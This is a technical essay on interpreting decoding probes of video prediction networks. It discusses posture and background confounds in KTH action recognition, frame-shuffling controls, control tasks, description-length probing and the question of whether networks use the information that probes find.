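Even if a probe decodes "boxing" more accurately from a trained video predictor than from the untrained and pixel baselines, it may not be detecting movement. People who are boxing hold their fists in front of their chest, which is visible in a single still image. The probe might also use the person's position in the frame, or the background if it differs between actions.

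Background is a minor concern in KTH. Each of the 25 people performed all six actions in the same four settings, so any given background or outfit appears about equally often with every action. Posture and position are harder to rule out as cues. Hassner (2013) points out in *A Critical Review* that datasets like KTH have static cameras, plain backgrounds and nothing blocking the view of the person, so silhouettes alone can be enough to recognise the action.

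### What coarse cues earn on KTH

A probe that separates the arm actions from the gaits (walking, jogging and running) but guesses within each group scores 33%, as noted earlier. Actions within a group can be difficult to tell apart even by eye, according to *Dynamic Feature Description in Human Action Recognition* (2011). But a probe that recognises all three arm actions and still guesses among the gaits does much better:

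$$\frac{1+1+1+\tfrac13+\tfrac13+\tfrac13}{6} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%$$

Both numbers follow from the same rule. If a probe can't distinguish between $m$ actions, its average accuracy on them is $1/m$, so together they add $m \times 1/m = 1$ to the numerator. A probe that perfectly separates six equally common actions into $g$ groups, but guesses within each group, therefore scores $g/6$.

| What the probe can tell apart | Groups | Accuracy |
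|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 17% |
| Arm actions from gaits | 2 | 33% |
| Arm actions, walking, and the two faster gaits | 3 | 50% |
| Each arm action, with the gaits as one group | 4 | 67% |
| Everything except jogging from running | 5 | 83% |
| All six actions | 6 | 100% |

A probe could score slightly higher than the 63% from HPNet's top module without distinguishing between the gaits at all. The 63% therefore doesn't show that the module represents all six categories. It doesn't rule that out either, because a probe that was right 63% of the time on every action would get the same average.

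### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix separates these cases. It has a row for each true action and a column for each label, and each cell contains the number of clips with that combination. Here is an invented example with 100 clips of each action:

| True action | Boxing | Waving | Clapping | Walking | Jogging | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 93 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waving | 2 | 94 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
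| Clapping | 4 | 4 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 34 | 33 |
| Jogging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Running | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 34 | 33 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 378 out of 600, or 63%. The probe never labels an arm action as a gait, and it is right about 93% of the time on arm actions, but it does no better than chance on gaits. If it were equally accurate on all six actions, every diagonal cell would contain 63, and the errors might be spread across both groups.

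In published work on KTH, the most common difficulty is telling jogging from running. This was the main confusion in *Slow Feature Analysis for Human Action Recognition* (2019). The system in *Action Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2014) was 82.7% accurate overall but labelled 38% of the running videos as jogging. One reason the paper gives is that one person may jog at the same rate as another runs. Some of these errors may therefore reflect the labels more than the features, and 100% accuracy may not be a realistic target for a probe.

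A confusion matrix shows which actions a probe can distinguish, but not what it uses to distinguish them. *Action Recognition with Image Based CNN Features* (2015) classified KTH videos using features that a convolutional network computed from images. It recognised 94.8% of the jogging clips and 86.2% of the running clips, and labelled the rest of these clips as another gait. Features designed for still images can therefore produce a confusion matrix with few errors.

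### Single frames and shuffled frames

To find out how much posture and position contribute, researchers can replace every frame of a clip with a copy of one frame, run the copies through the frozen predictor, and train and test a new probe on the resulting activity. If this single-frame probe scored 60% and the original scored 63%, movement would have added very little to the accuracy.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, ran a similar comparison to test whether video models recognise people by how they move, using 4,583 clips of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws. Their best general-purpose video model named the player in 98.6% of test clips, but an image model that received only the first frame reached 93.1%, so the video model's high accuracy alone does not show that it relied on movement. When they reduced the players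 to silhouettes, accuracy was 77.2% from the first frame and 98.4% from the video, so movement could add much more. The image and video models have different architectures, which may account for part of both gaps.

Researchers could also apply the original probe to the frozen clips without retraining it, to test whether that probe depended on movement. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proposes such a test for a classifier that was about 90% confident when it labelled clips "wash", even though an analysis of its decisions selected fewer than one frame in eight as important for motion. The sink or the running water may have been enough for the classifier to choose that label, in which case its confidence should fall little when the video is frozen.

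When a probe of a recurrent predictor is less accurate on frozen clips, the result is ambiguous unless a new probe was trained on those clips. The network learned from moving video, so a person frozen mid-stride may produce activity unlike anything in the original probe's training set, and that alone could make the original probe fail.

Shuffling the frames keeps all the postures and removes their order. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses both shuffled clips and repeated frames to make one part of a network rely on static cues. The two controls are useful together because a shuffled clip still shows the range of postures. Arms that are high in some frames and low in others suggest waving, whatever the order. With new probes for each condition, the expected results are:

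| What distinguishes the actions | One repeated frame | Shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|
| A typical posture or position | Little change | Little change |
| The range of postures or positions | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| The order of the postures | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

For HPNet's features, researchers have to shuffle frames within each five-frame block, because shuffling whole blocks would only reorder the same features. They should also do this with real video, not during dead reckoning, when shuffled input would spoil the predicted frames as well.

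Even when accuracy depends on frame order, the network may need very little memory. In *Action Snippets*, Schindler and Van Gool (2008) classified about 90% of actions correctly on standard datasets using the body's shape and the optic flow at a single frame. Optic flow is the speed and direction of movement at each point in the image, so measuring it takes at least two neighbouring frames. With five to seven frames (one HPNet block or slightly more), their system did about as well as with the whole video.

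Shuffling the training videos tests whether the network needs ordered video to become sensitive to movement. Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a stack of four feedforward networks in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*. The lowest network predicts the next video frame, and each of the others predicts the next activity of the network below it.

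They tested individual units with drifting gratings (moving striped patterns). The stripes look the same whether they drift left or right, so a unit that responds to only one direction must be sensitive to movement. Shuffling the frames of the training clips reduced the numbers of units resembling the two main types of orientation-selective cell in the visual cortex to about 4% and 13% of their usual levels.

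Singer and colleagues also used plaids, made of two gratings drifting at different angles. A plaid as a whole moves in a direction between those of its gratings, so it can show whether a unit follows the whole pattern or only its parts. Only three of the 37 direction-selective units in the top network followed the whole pattern, and none did after training on shuffled frames.

### Two labels that vary independently

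A drawback of filmed actions is that posture and movement occur together. In synthetic video, researchers can choose the object and its movement separately, then decode both from the same activity. Jiang and Rao (2024) did this in *Dynamic predictive coding*, using a two-level recurrent predictor and a version of Moving MNIST. Each of their 10,000 sequences showed one handwritten digit moving up, down, left or right at a fixed speed for ten frames and reversing when it hit an edge. They trained the predictor on 9,000 of the sequences.

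The lower level has a state $r_t$ that generates the current frame $I_t$. The higher level has a state $r^h$ that determines how the lower state changes from one frame to the next. Leaving out the noise terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
I_t &= U r_t\\
w &= \mathcal{H}(r^h), \qquad V = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k V_k\\
r_{t+1} &= \text{ReLU}(V r_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

$U$ contains learned image features, and each $V_k$ is a learned rule for getting from one state to the next. A small network, $\mathcal{H}$, turns the higher state into weights $w$ that mix these rules. As each frame arrives, the program adjusts both states to reduce the prediction error. If a digit keeps moving left, the same mixture still predicts its movement and the higher state hardly changes. When the digit bounces, the prediction fails and the higher state shifts.

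Jiang and Rao then trained classifiers on each level, with tenfold cross-validation:

| Label | Lower level | Higher level | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of motion | 46.5% | 73.9% | 26.0% |
| Digit identity | 76.1% | 20.9% | About 10% |

The 26.0% is the share of the most common direction in the test set. The chance level for digits assumes that all ten are equally common.

This pattern is a double dissociation, meaning that each level gives the better score on a different label. It is stronger evidence than a single rising curve such as HPNet's, because differences in layer size or pooling can make one curve rise. If one level were simply easier to decode, its scores would be higher for both direction and digit identity. Here, direction rises by 27 percentage points and identity falls by 55, so the levels must differ in what information they make available.

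That difference may not come entirely from learning. In this model, the higher level can affect the predicted frames only by changing how the lower state moves, so information about a digit's shape is of little use there. Jiang and Rao attribute the separation to the structure of the model. An untrained baseline would show how much training contributed. The separation is also incomplete, since 20.9% is about twice chance for digits.

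The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, so the scores don't measure what is linearly decodable. A linear probe might produce a different pattern of scores.

They found a second dissociation in a three-level version, after adding digits that turned clockwise at the edges instead of reversing. They decoded bounce type and direction from the mixing weights that each upper level sends down. Bounce type was easier to decode from the third level's weights (92.7%, against 66.4% from the second level's), and direction from the second level's (74.5%, against 38.0% from the third's).

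This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had already supplied the division that the classifier later detected. Before training the full model, Jiang and Rao trained one transition rule on reversing digits and another on clockwise ones, then gave both rules to the three-level network. The third level only had to select between them.

Decoding the second label also reveals when appearance has leaked into a supposed code for movement. Drozdov, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2024), in *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, trained a non-recurrent network on digits that moved horizontally for three frames, then switched at random to one of five directions. They gave it an extra variable to record the switch, which it inferred from the later frames, and trained linear probes on three versions of that variable:

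| Form of the variable | Switch in direction | Digit identity |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of one in five | 79.7% | 11.4% |
| 20 numbers, about 80% of them zero | 94.7% | 31.6% |
| 20 numbers, about 20% of them zero | 99.5% | 57.6% |

The last version has the highest movement score, but it also contains the most information about which digit is moving. Only the version with the lowest movement score separates movement from digit identity.

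### Speed, direction and plausibility in video world models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) separated movement itself into parts. World models are networks whose internal representations of an environment support prediction or planning. The study's world models were three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, all trained to fill in hidden patches of video. V-JEPA 2 predicts its own features for the missing patches, while VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs their pixels.

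Joseph and colleagues generated 392 videos for the probes, one for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Each video showed one ball rolling across a floor, and the ball, lighting and camera were the same in every video. Because each speed occurred equally often with each direction, knowing one did not help predict the other.

Linear probes could decode speed from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably decodable only about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes on a separate set of videos began to distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. Accuracy on that task rose from about 50% (chance) to 85–95% in the V-JEPA 2 models. Both kinds of information peaked in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. Probes for detecting shuffled video showed a similar pattern,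 but probes for counting objects and classifying photographs did not, so the change at one third does not occur for every label.

To see how the network represents direction, Joseph and colleagues fitted a curve to the activity $y$ of each unit for a ball moving at angle $\theta$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta$$

A unit that fits this curve has one preferred direction and responds less the more the ball's direction differs from it. In layer 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 Large, the preferred directions covered the full circle and formed a ring, but in the first layer they were disorganised. Speed did not form a ring.

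The network also encodes direction across many dimensions. The researchers trained a probe, removed the part of the activity it used, and repeated this on what remained until the probes failed. Around the middle of the network, they could extract roughly 40 to 50 independent features for direction, compared with about 20 for plausibility (whether an event is physically possible).

Since direction and plausibility become decodable at the same depth, the network might use one code for both. Joseph and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the space used by the plausibility probes lay inside the space used by the direction probes. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two spaces, the overlap is:

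$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_A^{\top}Q_B\rVert_F^2}{\dim(B)}, \qquad \text{expected for random spaces} = \frac{\dim(A)}{d}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_A^{\top}Q_B$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the layer, here 1,024. In layer 8, the direction space had 136 dimensions, so a random space of that size would contain 13.3% of the plausibility space. The measured overlap was 12.9%. In the last four layers, the direction space had grown to 400 dimensions, which raises the overlap expected by chance to $400/1024$, or 39%. The measured overlap was also about 39%, so its rise is not evidence that the two spaces converge.

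Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse its representation of direction to compute plausibility. This may be too strong, because an earlier layer could use direction in a nonlinear calculation and store the result along new dimensions, where this measure would find no overlap. The two sets of probes were also trained on different videos. But the result shows that two labels can become decodable at the same depth without sharing a linear code, so a curve that rises for all six KTH actions needn't reflect a single general representation of movement.

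These networks are transformers that process all the frames of a clip together, with no recurrent state passed from one frame to the next. There is no reason to expect direction to appear a third of the way up PredNet or HPNet, which have only a few modules. The method of using independently varied stimuli, a separate probe for each part of the movement, and a comparison with random spaces does carry over to recurrent stacks.

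### Transfer to new people, scenes and speeds

Even the ball videos contain a cue from appearance. A ball moving at 7 metres per second travels about 4.4 metres between the first frame and the last, and every ball starts within 2 metres of the centre along each axis. A fast ball rolling to the right must therefore finish right of centre, so a probe could decode its direction from its final position. Researchers who probe a recurrent predictor at the last frame can remove this cue by choosing starting points so that balls moving in every direction finish in the same set of places.

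Another remedy is a transfer test, in which researchers train the probe under some conditions and test it under others. Joseph and colleagues trained direction probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the new half improved sharply about a third of the way through the network. In earlier layers, information about direction was tied to particular places in the image.

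Splitting KTH by person already tests transfer, and the four settings allow a second test. The clips were filmed outdoors, outdoors with changes in scale, outdoors with different clothes, and indoors, so researchers can train a probe on three settings and test it on the fourth. Holding out the clips with changes in scale would be especially informative, because a probe that relies on a hand being in a particular place should do badly when the person is nearer to the camera or further away.

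For Moving MNIST, the equivalent is to train a direction probe on the digits 0 to 4 and test it on 5 to 9. For the rolling balls, it is to train on the slower speeds and test on the faster ones. In KTH, speed helps distinguish the gaits, but dropping every other frame would double the apparent speed. If a probe then labelled walking clips as running, it must have relied on speed more than on the form of the stride.

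The basketball study shows how badly an accurate model can fail such a test. In their main comparison, Lei and colleagues divided each player's clips at random, so the same jerseys appeared in training and testing. They then divided the clips again so that every player wore different jerseys in the two sets:

| Input to the video model | Same jerseys | Different jerseys |
|---|---|---|
| Full appearance | 98.6% | 5.3% |
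| Silhouettes | 98.4% | 89.1% |

With the same jerseys, the scores don't distinguish a model that recognises clothing from one that recognises a way of shooting. The full-appearance videos contained all the movement in the silhouettes, but the model had learned to rely on an easier cue. Lei and colleagues retrained the whole network for each type of input, but a linear probe can make the same mistake, because it learns to use whatever cue best separates the labels in its training clips.

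A layer may carry information about movement even if a probe trained on it fails to transfer. The probe may have relied on a cue that worked only in the training clips, and training it on more varied clips might recover the movement. A probe can also transfer by detecting posture. Raised fists look much the same on a new person, in new clothes and in a new place, so a boxing probe that passes all these tests still needs the single-frame control.

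## What the choice of probe changes

A decoding score depends on the classifier as well as the network. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Saying that a layer "represents" boxing can mean that its activity contains information about the action in some form, however tangled, or that the action can be decoded linearly. A probe may also succeed by learning most of the recognition itself, from activity little better organised than pixels. Different probes suit different meanings of "represents", and researchers have disagreed sharply about which to use.

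### Information can't increase along a feedforward path

Mutual information measures how many bits one variable provides about another, on average. If $Y$ is the action, $R$ is a layer's activity and $f$ is any fixed computation, the data processing inequality states:

$$I(Y; f(R)) \le I(Y; R)$$

Processing can lose information about the action but can't add any. HPNet's feature units are a clear case, because each module computes its features entirely from those of the module below:

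$$I(Y;R_4) \le I(Y;R_3) \le I(Y;R_2) \le I(Y;R_1)$$

Decoding accuracy goes the other way, rising from 26% in the bottom module to 63% in the top one. Both can be true because putting frozen copies of modules 2 to 4 in front of the classifier that scored 63% on $R_4$ makes a classifier that takes $R_1$ as input and also scores 63%.

Fano's inequality converts an accuracy into a minimum amount of information. For $c$ equally common classes and an error rate $e$:

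$$I(Y;R) \ge \log_2 c - h(e) - e\log_2(c-1), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Naming one of six actions takes 2.58 bits. An accuracy of 63% guarantees that the top module provides at least 0.78 bits, so the bottom module must provide at least as much, although its own accuracy of 26% guarantees only 0.04 bits. The rise in accuracy therefore shows that HPNet's upper modules make information about the action easier to decode, not that they add any.

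This holds for the whole activity of a layer, but not necessarily for averages of it. If Qiu and colleagues averaged each map into a single number before classifying, the averages from the bottom module could have contained less information than those from the top one.

### Memory and feedback

Recurrent states don't form such a chain. HPNet's top recurrent output $H_4$ depends on its own previous value and on features from below. The published algorithm updates $H_4$ before $H_3$ and passes the new value down. Since $H_4$ is not a function of $H_3$ at the same step, it can contain information that $H_3$ lacks.

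Suppose a lower layer keeps half of its memory at each step and an upper layer keeps 95%. Ten steps after a person raises an arm, the upper layer retains about 60% of the original signal and the lower layer about 0.1%, which noise or rounding could easily swamp. A probe at that step might score higher on the upper layer because the lower layer has really lost the information.

The limit applies again when the whole history is available. In a plain stack of ConvLSTMs, the bottom layer's outputs over all the steps so far determine every state above them. No state can contain more information about the action than the frames the network has received. Researchers could therefore probe each layer twice, once at a single step and once with all the steps joined. If the upper layer's advantage disappears when the steps are joined, longer memory is a likely explanation.

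### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful enough probe with enough data could learn to recognise actions from any layer that preserves the video, so a high score might reflect the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always have the preposition tag. Grammar doesn't help predict these random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

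Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the probe used most of its extra capacity to memorise. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did little to improve the selectivity of the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers.

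Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 and 31.4 respectively. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to decode there. The lower layers of a video predictor are similarly close to their input, and a particular coat or background may be easier to decode from them.

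### A control task for video

KTH has no words, so researchers need something else that recurs in both training and test clips. Recordings are an obvious choice. There are about 600, one for each combination of person, action and setting. A control task could work like this:

1. Give each recording one of the six action labels at random, and use that label for every clip from it.
2. Train on clips from the first half of each recording and test on clips from the second half.
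3. For every layer, train the same type of probe once on the real labels and once on the arbitrary ones.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

This breaks the usual rule of splitting by person, but the control task can't work otherwise. Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus chance on the rest. If every test recording is new, every probe scores at chance, about 17%, whatever its capacity, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The label-shuffling tests described earlier have the same limitation when the test people are new. They can show that a score is better than guessing, but not how much the probe could memorise.

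The reasoning about word types only partly carries over. Each KTH recording shows only one action, so a probe that memorises recordings will do well on the real labels too. A flattened HPNet module also has far more values than there are recordings, so even a linear probe could memorise them all, and selectivity might be close to zero in every layer. Reducing each layer to the same small number of dimensions before training the probe would make the comparison more useful.

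More importantly, memorising recordings can't help a probe classify people it has never seen. A probe could still score highly on new people by building its own general boxing detector from simple features. A memory test doesn't measure that ability, so the untrained baseline and the pixel probe are better checks for it.

Control tasks can also test whether a probe relies on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a language model's intermediate states would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control task gave each position in the chain a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher than the second control,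 by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

For KTH, researchers could divide the frame into vertical strips and shuffle the action labels among clips in which the person stands in the same strip at the same time step. This would preserve the relation between location and action but remove any other relation between the clips and their labels. A probe that did no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones would probably be using only location. Researchers should run this control at every layer, because such baselines can vary with depth. In language models, *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) found that baseline accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points between layers.

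### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort the probe needs instead of restricting it. In their setup, a sender has the network's activity and the label for every clip, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activity. If both have the same trained probe, a label that the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so better predictions shorten the message. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for this.

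Voita and Titov calculate this cost in two ways. The variational code adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The online code sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

$$L = n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{J}\ \sum_{m\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m\mid h_m)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $J$ is the number of blocks, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $B_j$ is the set of clips in block $j$. The probe trained on all blocks before block $j$ assigns probability $q_{j-1}(y_m\mid h_m)$ to the correct label $y_m$ of clip $m$, given the activity $h_m$. No probe has been trained before the first block, so each label in that block takes $\log_2 K$ bits to encode.

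This example uses 16 people with 96 clips each and two invented layers. For simplicity, we assume the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| People in the block | Clips | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 192 | 1/6 | 496 | 1/6 | 496 |
| 3–4 | 192 | 0.50 | 192 | 0.20 | 446 |
| 5–8 | 384 | 0.70 | 198 | 0.35 | 582 |
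| 9–16 | 768 | 0.80 | 247 | 0.80 | 247 |
| Total | 1,536 | | 1,133 | | 1,771 |

The two probes end up equally good, so a test after training on everyone might not distinguish the layers. Layer B's code is more than 50% longer than the other layer's because its probe had to train on more people to become that good. All of a person's clips should go in the same block. If near-copies of a clip fell into different blocks, the probe could shorten the code by recognising recordings it had already seen.

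In Voita and Titov's tests on the first layer of ELMo, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on a control task with arbitrary tags. The probe learned the arbitrary tags quite accurately, but they required much longer codes. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the arbitrary ones, and the online code took 96 and 515. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe. It left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real task, but 272 and 260 for the control task.

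On the layer below, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the control task's arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real tags (93.7%), but the code for the real tags was still shorter, at 163 kilobits against 267. Of ten versions of the probe tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the arbitrary tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

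The gap between trained and untrained networks was also wider when measured by code length than by accuracy. On a larger set of texts, part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word layer. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 kilobits for the random one. A code gets longer as the dataset grows, so researchers can compare lengths only for the same set of labels.

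### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers shouldn't restrict the probe at all. They define probing as estimating mutual information, and any probe $q$ gives a lower limit:

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y)-H_q(Y\mid R)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H_q(Y\mid R)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode a new label using the probe's predictions. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", since a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

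They also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. A lookup table can solve the control task without learned weights, by returning the tag each word had in training.

But Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their position. The language model BERT almost certainly produces different activity for every sentence, so in principle the activity contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about BERT. They conclude that future work should focus on how easy the information is to extract, but they don't offer a measure of this.

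Two of them later did. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out that the earlier analysis assumes unlimited data, in which case nobody would need a pretrained network. They define the information available to a probe that has trained on a particular dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples:

$$I_\theta(R\to Y\mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y\mid d_N)-H_\theta(Y\mid R, d_N)$$

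Both terms are average log losses in bits on new examples, the first without the activity and the second with it. The data processing inequality does not hold for this quantity, so a later layer can provide more usable information than an earlier one. The quantity can also be negative. With very few training examples, BERT's many dimensions led the probe to overfit, and it predicted grammatical relations worse than a baseline that ignored the activity.

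*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also criticises control tasks. It tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on random labels, because representations contain word identity, which the control task requires. Similarly, a high score on arbitrary labels for recordings could mean that the network represents clothing well. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) is less critical, concluding that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to control a probe.

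For HPNet, the most accurate probe would only show that the information is present, which was not in doubt. An ideal classifier would score at least as high on the bottom module as on the top one, so accuracy would no longer rise from bottom to top. Qiu and colleagues claim that their network *organises* movements into a hierarchy, and testing that requires a limited probe or a measure of how hard the information is to extract, such as code length.

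### Three probes on the same video models

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on large pretrained video models. These models aren't recurrent, but the results show how much the probe can matter. One test used pairs of nearly identical videos, one physically plausible and the other not. A pair counted as correct only if the probe classified both videos correctly, so guessing independently on each video would score 25%.

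The linear and multilayer probes received the model's activity averaged over all places and times in the clip. The temporal attention probe received the whole sequence of activity and learned which parts to combine. The table gives pair consistency at each model's best layer.

| Model | Linear | Multilayer | Temporal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
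| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2% | 71.9% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |

For the three V-JEPA models, scores rise from 43–48% with a linear probe to 72–88% with a multilayer probe and 92–95% with temporal attention. The ranking also changes with the probe. LTX-Video, a video generator, scores highest of the models with a linear probe and lowest with temporal attention.

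The first two probes take the same averaged activity as input, so the gap between them is good evidence that this activity contained information about plausibility that was not linearly decodable. The further gain from attention is harder to explain because that probe has both a richer input and more capacity. It may have used details that averaging removed. A linear probe on the full sequence would help separate these effects.

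Punzo and colleagues also retrained the attention probe on labels they had shuffled within each pair. Accuracy on individual videos fell to about 50%, and they conclude that the original scores don't come from probe capacity alone. The control only weakly supports this conclusion, because the training and test pairs don't overlap and no probe, however powerful, could beat chance on arbitrary labels. The result is evidence against a flaw in the scoring, but the attention probe might still have learned to judge plausibility largely by itself. Running the probe on the same models with random weights would be a better test.

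A more complex probe doesn't always score higher. On a second benchmark, IntPhys2, V-JEPA scored 48.4% with a linear probe, 45.8% with a multilayer probe and 64.7% with an attention probe. The test set had only 51 scenes, so each scene changed the score by about two percentage points. In some of the language-processing models Jiang studied, a probe with a hidden layer also recovered no more than a linear probe did. At one model layer, it scored 0.525, while the linear probe scored 0.560.

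### What a low linear score leaves open

Braun describes a negative probe result as weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. With limited data, it may not show even that, because a flattened layer can have far more values than there are training clips. A linear boundary that works for people outside the training clips could exist without the probe finding it.

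Training accuracy helps distinguish these cases. If the probe gets 100% on its training clips and 26% on new people, it has overfitted, and training it on more people might raise the score on new people. If researchers reduce the layer to 50 dimensions, use almost no penalty on large weights, and still get a low score on the training clips, that is much better evidence that no flat boundary separates the actions in those dimensions. The reduction may have discarded useful information, however.

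The penalty can also create differences between layers. If one layer's activity is a tenth as large as another's but otherwise identical, the probe needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions. The penalty $\alpha\lVert W\rVert^2$ is then a hundred times as large, so the fitted probe may predict less accurately. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling each layer's activity and choosing $\alpha$ separately for each layer.

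Sample size also affects the comparison with untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which trained and untrained language models gave almost the same part-of-speech accuracy until the researchers cut the probe's training data. The trained models were then clearly better. Pimentel and Cotterell found that random word representations slowly caught up with trained ones as the probe's dataset grew. A gap measured on 16 people may therefore shrink with 100, so a plot of accuracy against the number of people is more informative than a single score.

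A low linear score doesn't rule out success with other simple classifiers either. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the distances between clips, while a linear probe can rely on a few directions and ignore the rest, so each can succeed where the other fails. Gütlin and colleagues' PredNet did far better with a nearest-neighbour classifier than with a linear probe, though near-duplicate clips may explain part of that gap. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, found the reverse mismatch in small networks learning arithmetic. Measurements of a network could predict how it would respond to a change in training, but they didn't reliably identify which networks from other training runs would respond alike.

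PredNet's scores of 16% to 19% on KTH therefore show only that the classifier Qiu and colleagues used couldn't extract much about the six actions from the recurrent outputs during dead reckoning. If the classifier was linear and well tuned, those outputs probably didn't separate the actions well along a few consistent directions. The scores don't show what a probe could decode from PredNet's memory states, or from the same outputs while the model was still receiving real frames.

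## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

A probe can decode an action from activity that has no effect on the network's predictions. Even if the probe's accuracy exceeds the untrained baseline and stays high under the stimulus controls and with a different probe, the network may not use the action to predict the next frame. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the prediction.

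Qiu and colleagues suggest that HPNet uses the information the probe finds. They write that its better long-range predictions "might be attributed to" the semantically meaningful features it has learned. Their evidence is that the model with the highest decoding accuracy also predicts best.

### Does better decoding go with better prediction?

The table adds a version of HPNet that receives five frames at a time but predicts only one. It also includes similarity scores (SSIM) for Moving MNIST, the videos of bouncing digits. The decoding scores are for KTH, at each model's best layer.

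| Predictor | SSIM, KTH | SSIM, Moving MNIST | Decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNet, five frames in, five out | 0.882 | 0.915 | 63% |
| PredRNN++ | 0.865 | 0.872 | 30% |
| HPNet, five frames in, one out | 0.784 | 0.793 | – |
| HPNet, one frame in, one out | 0.701 | 0.692 | – |
| PredNet | 0.656 | 0.658 | 19% |

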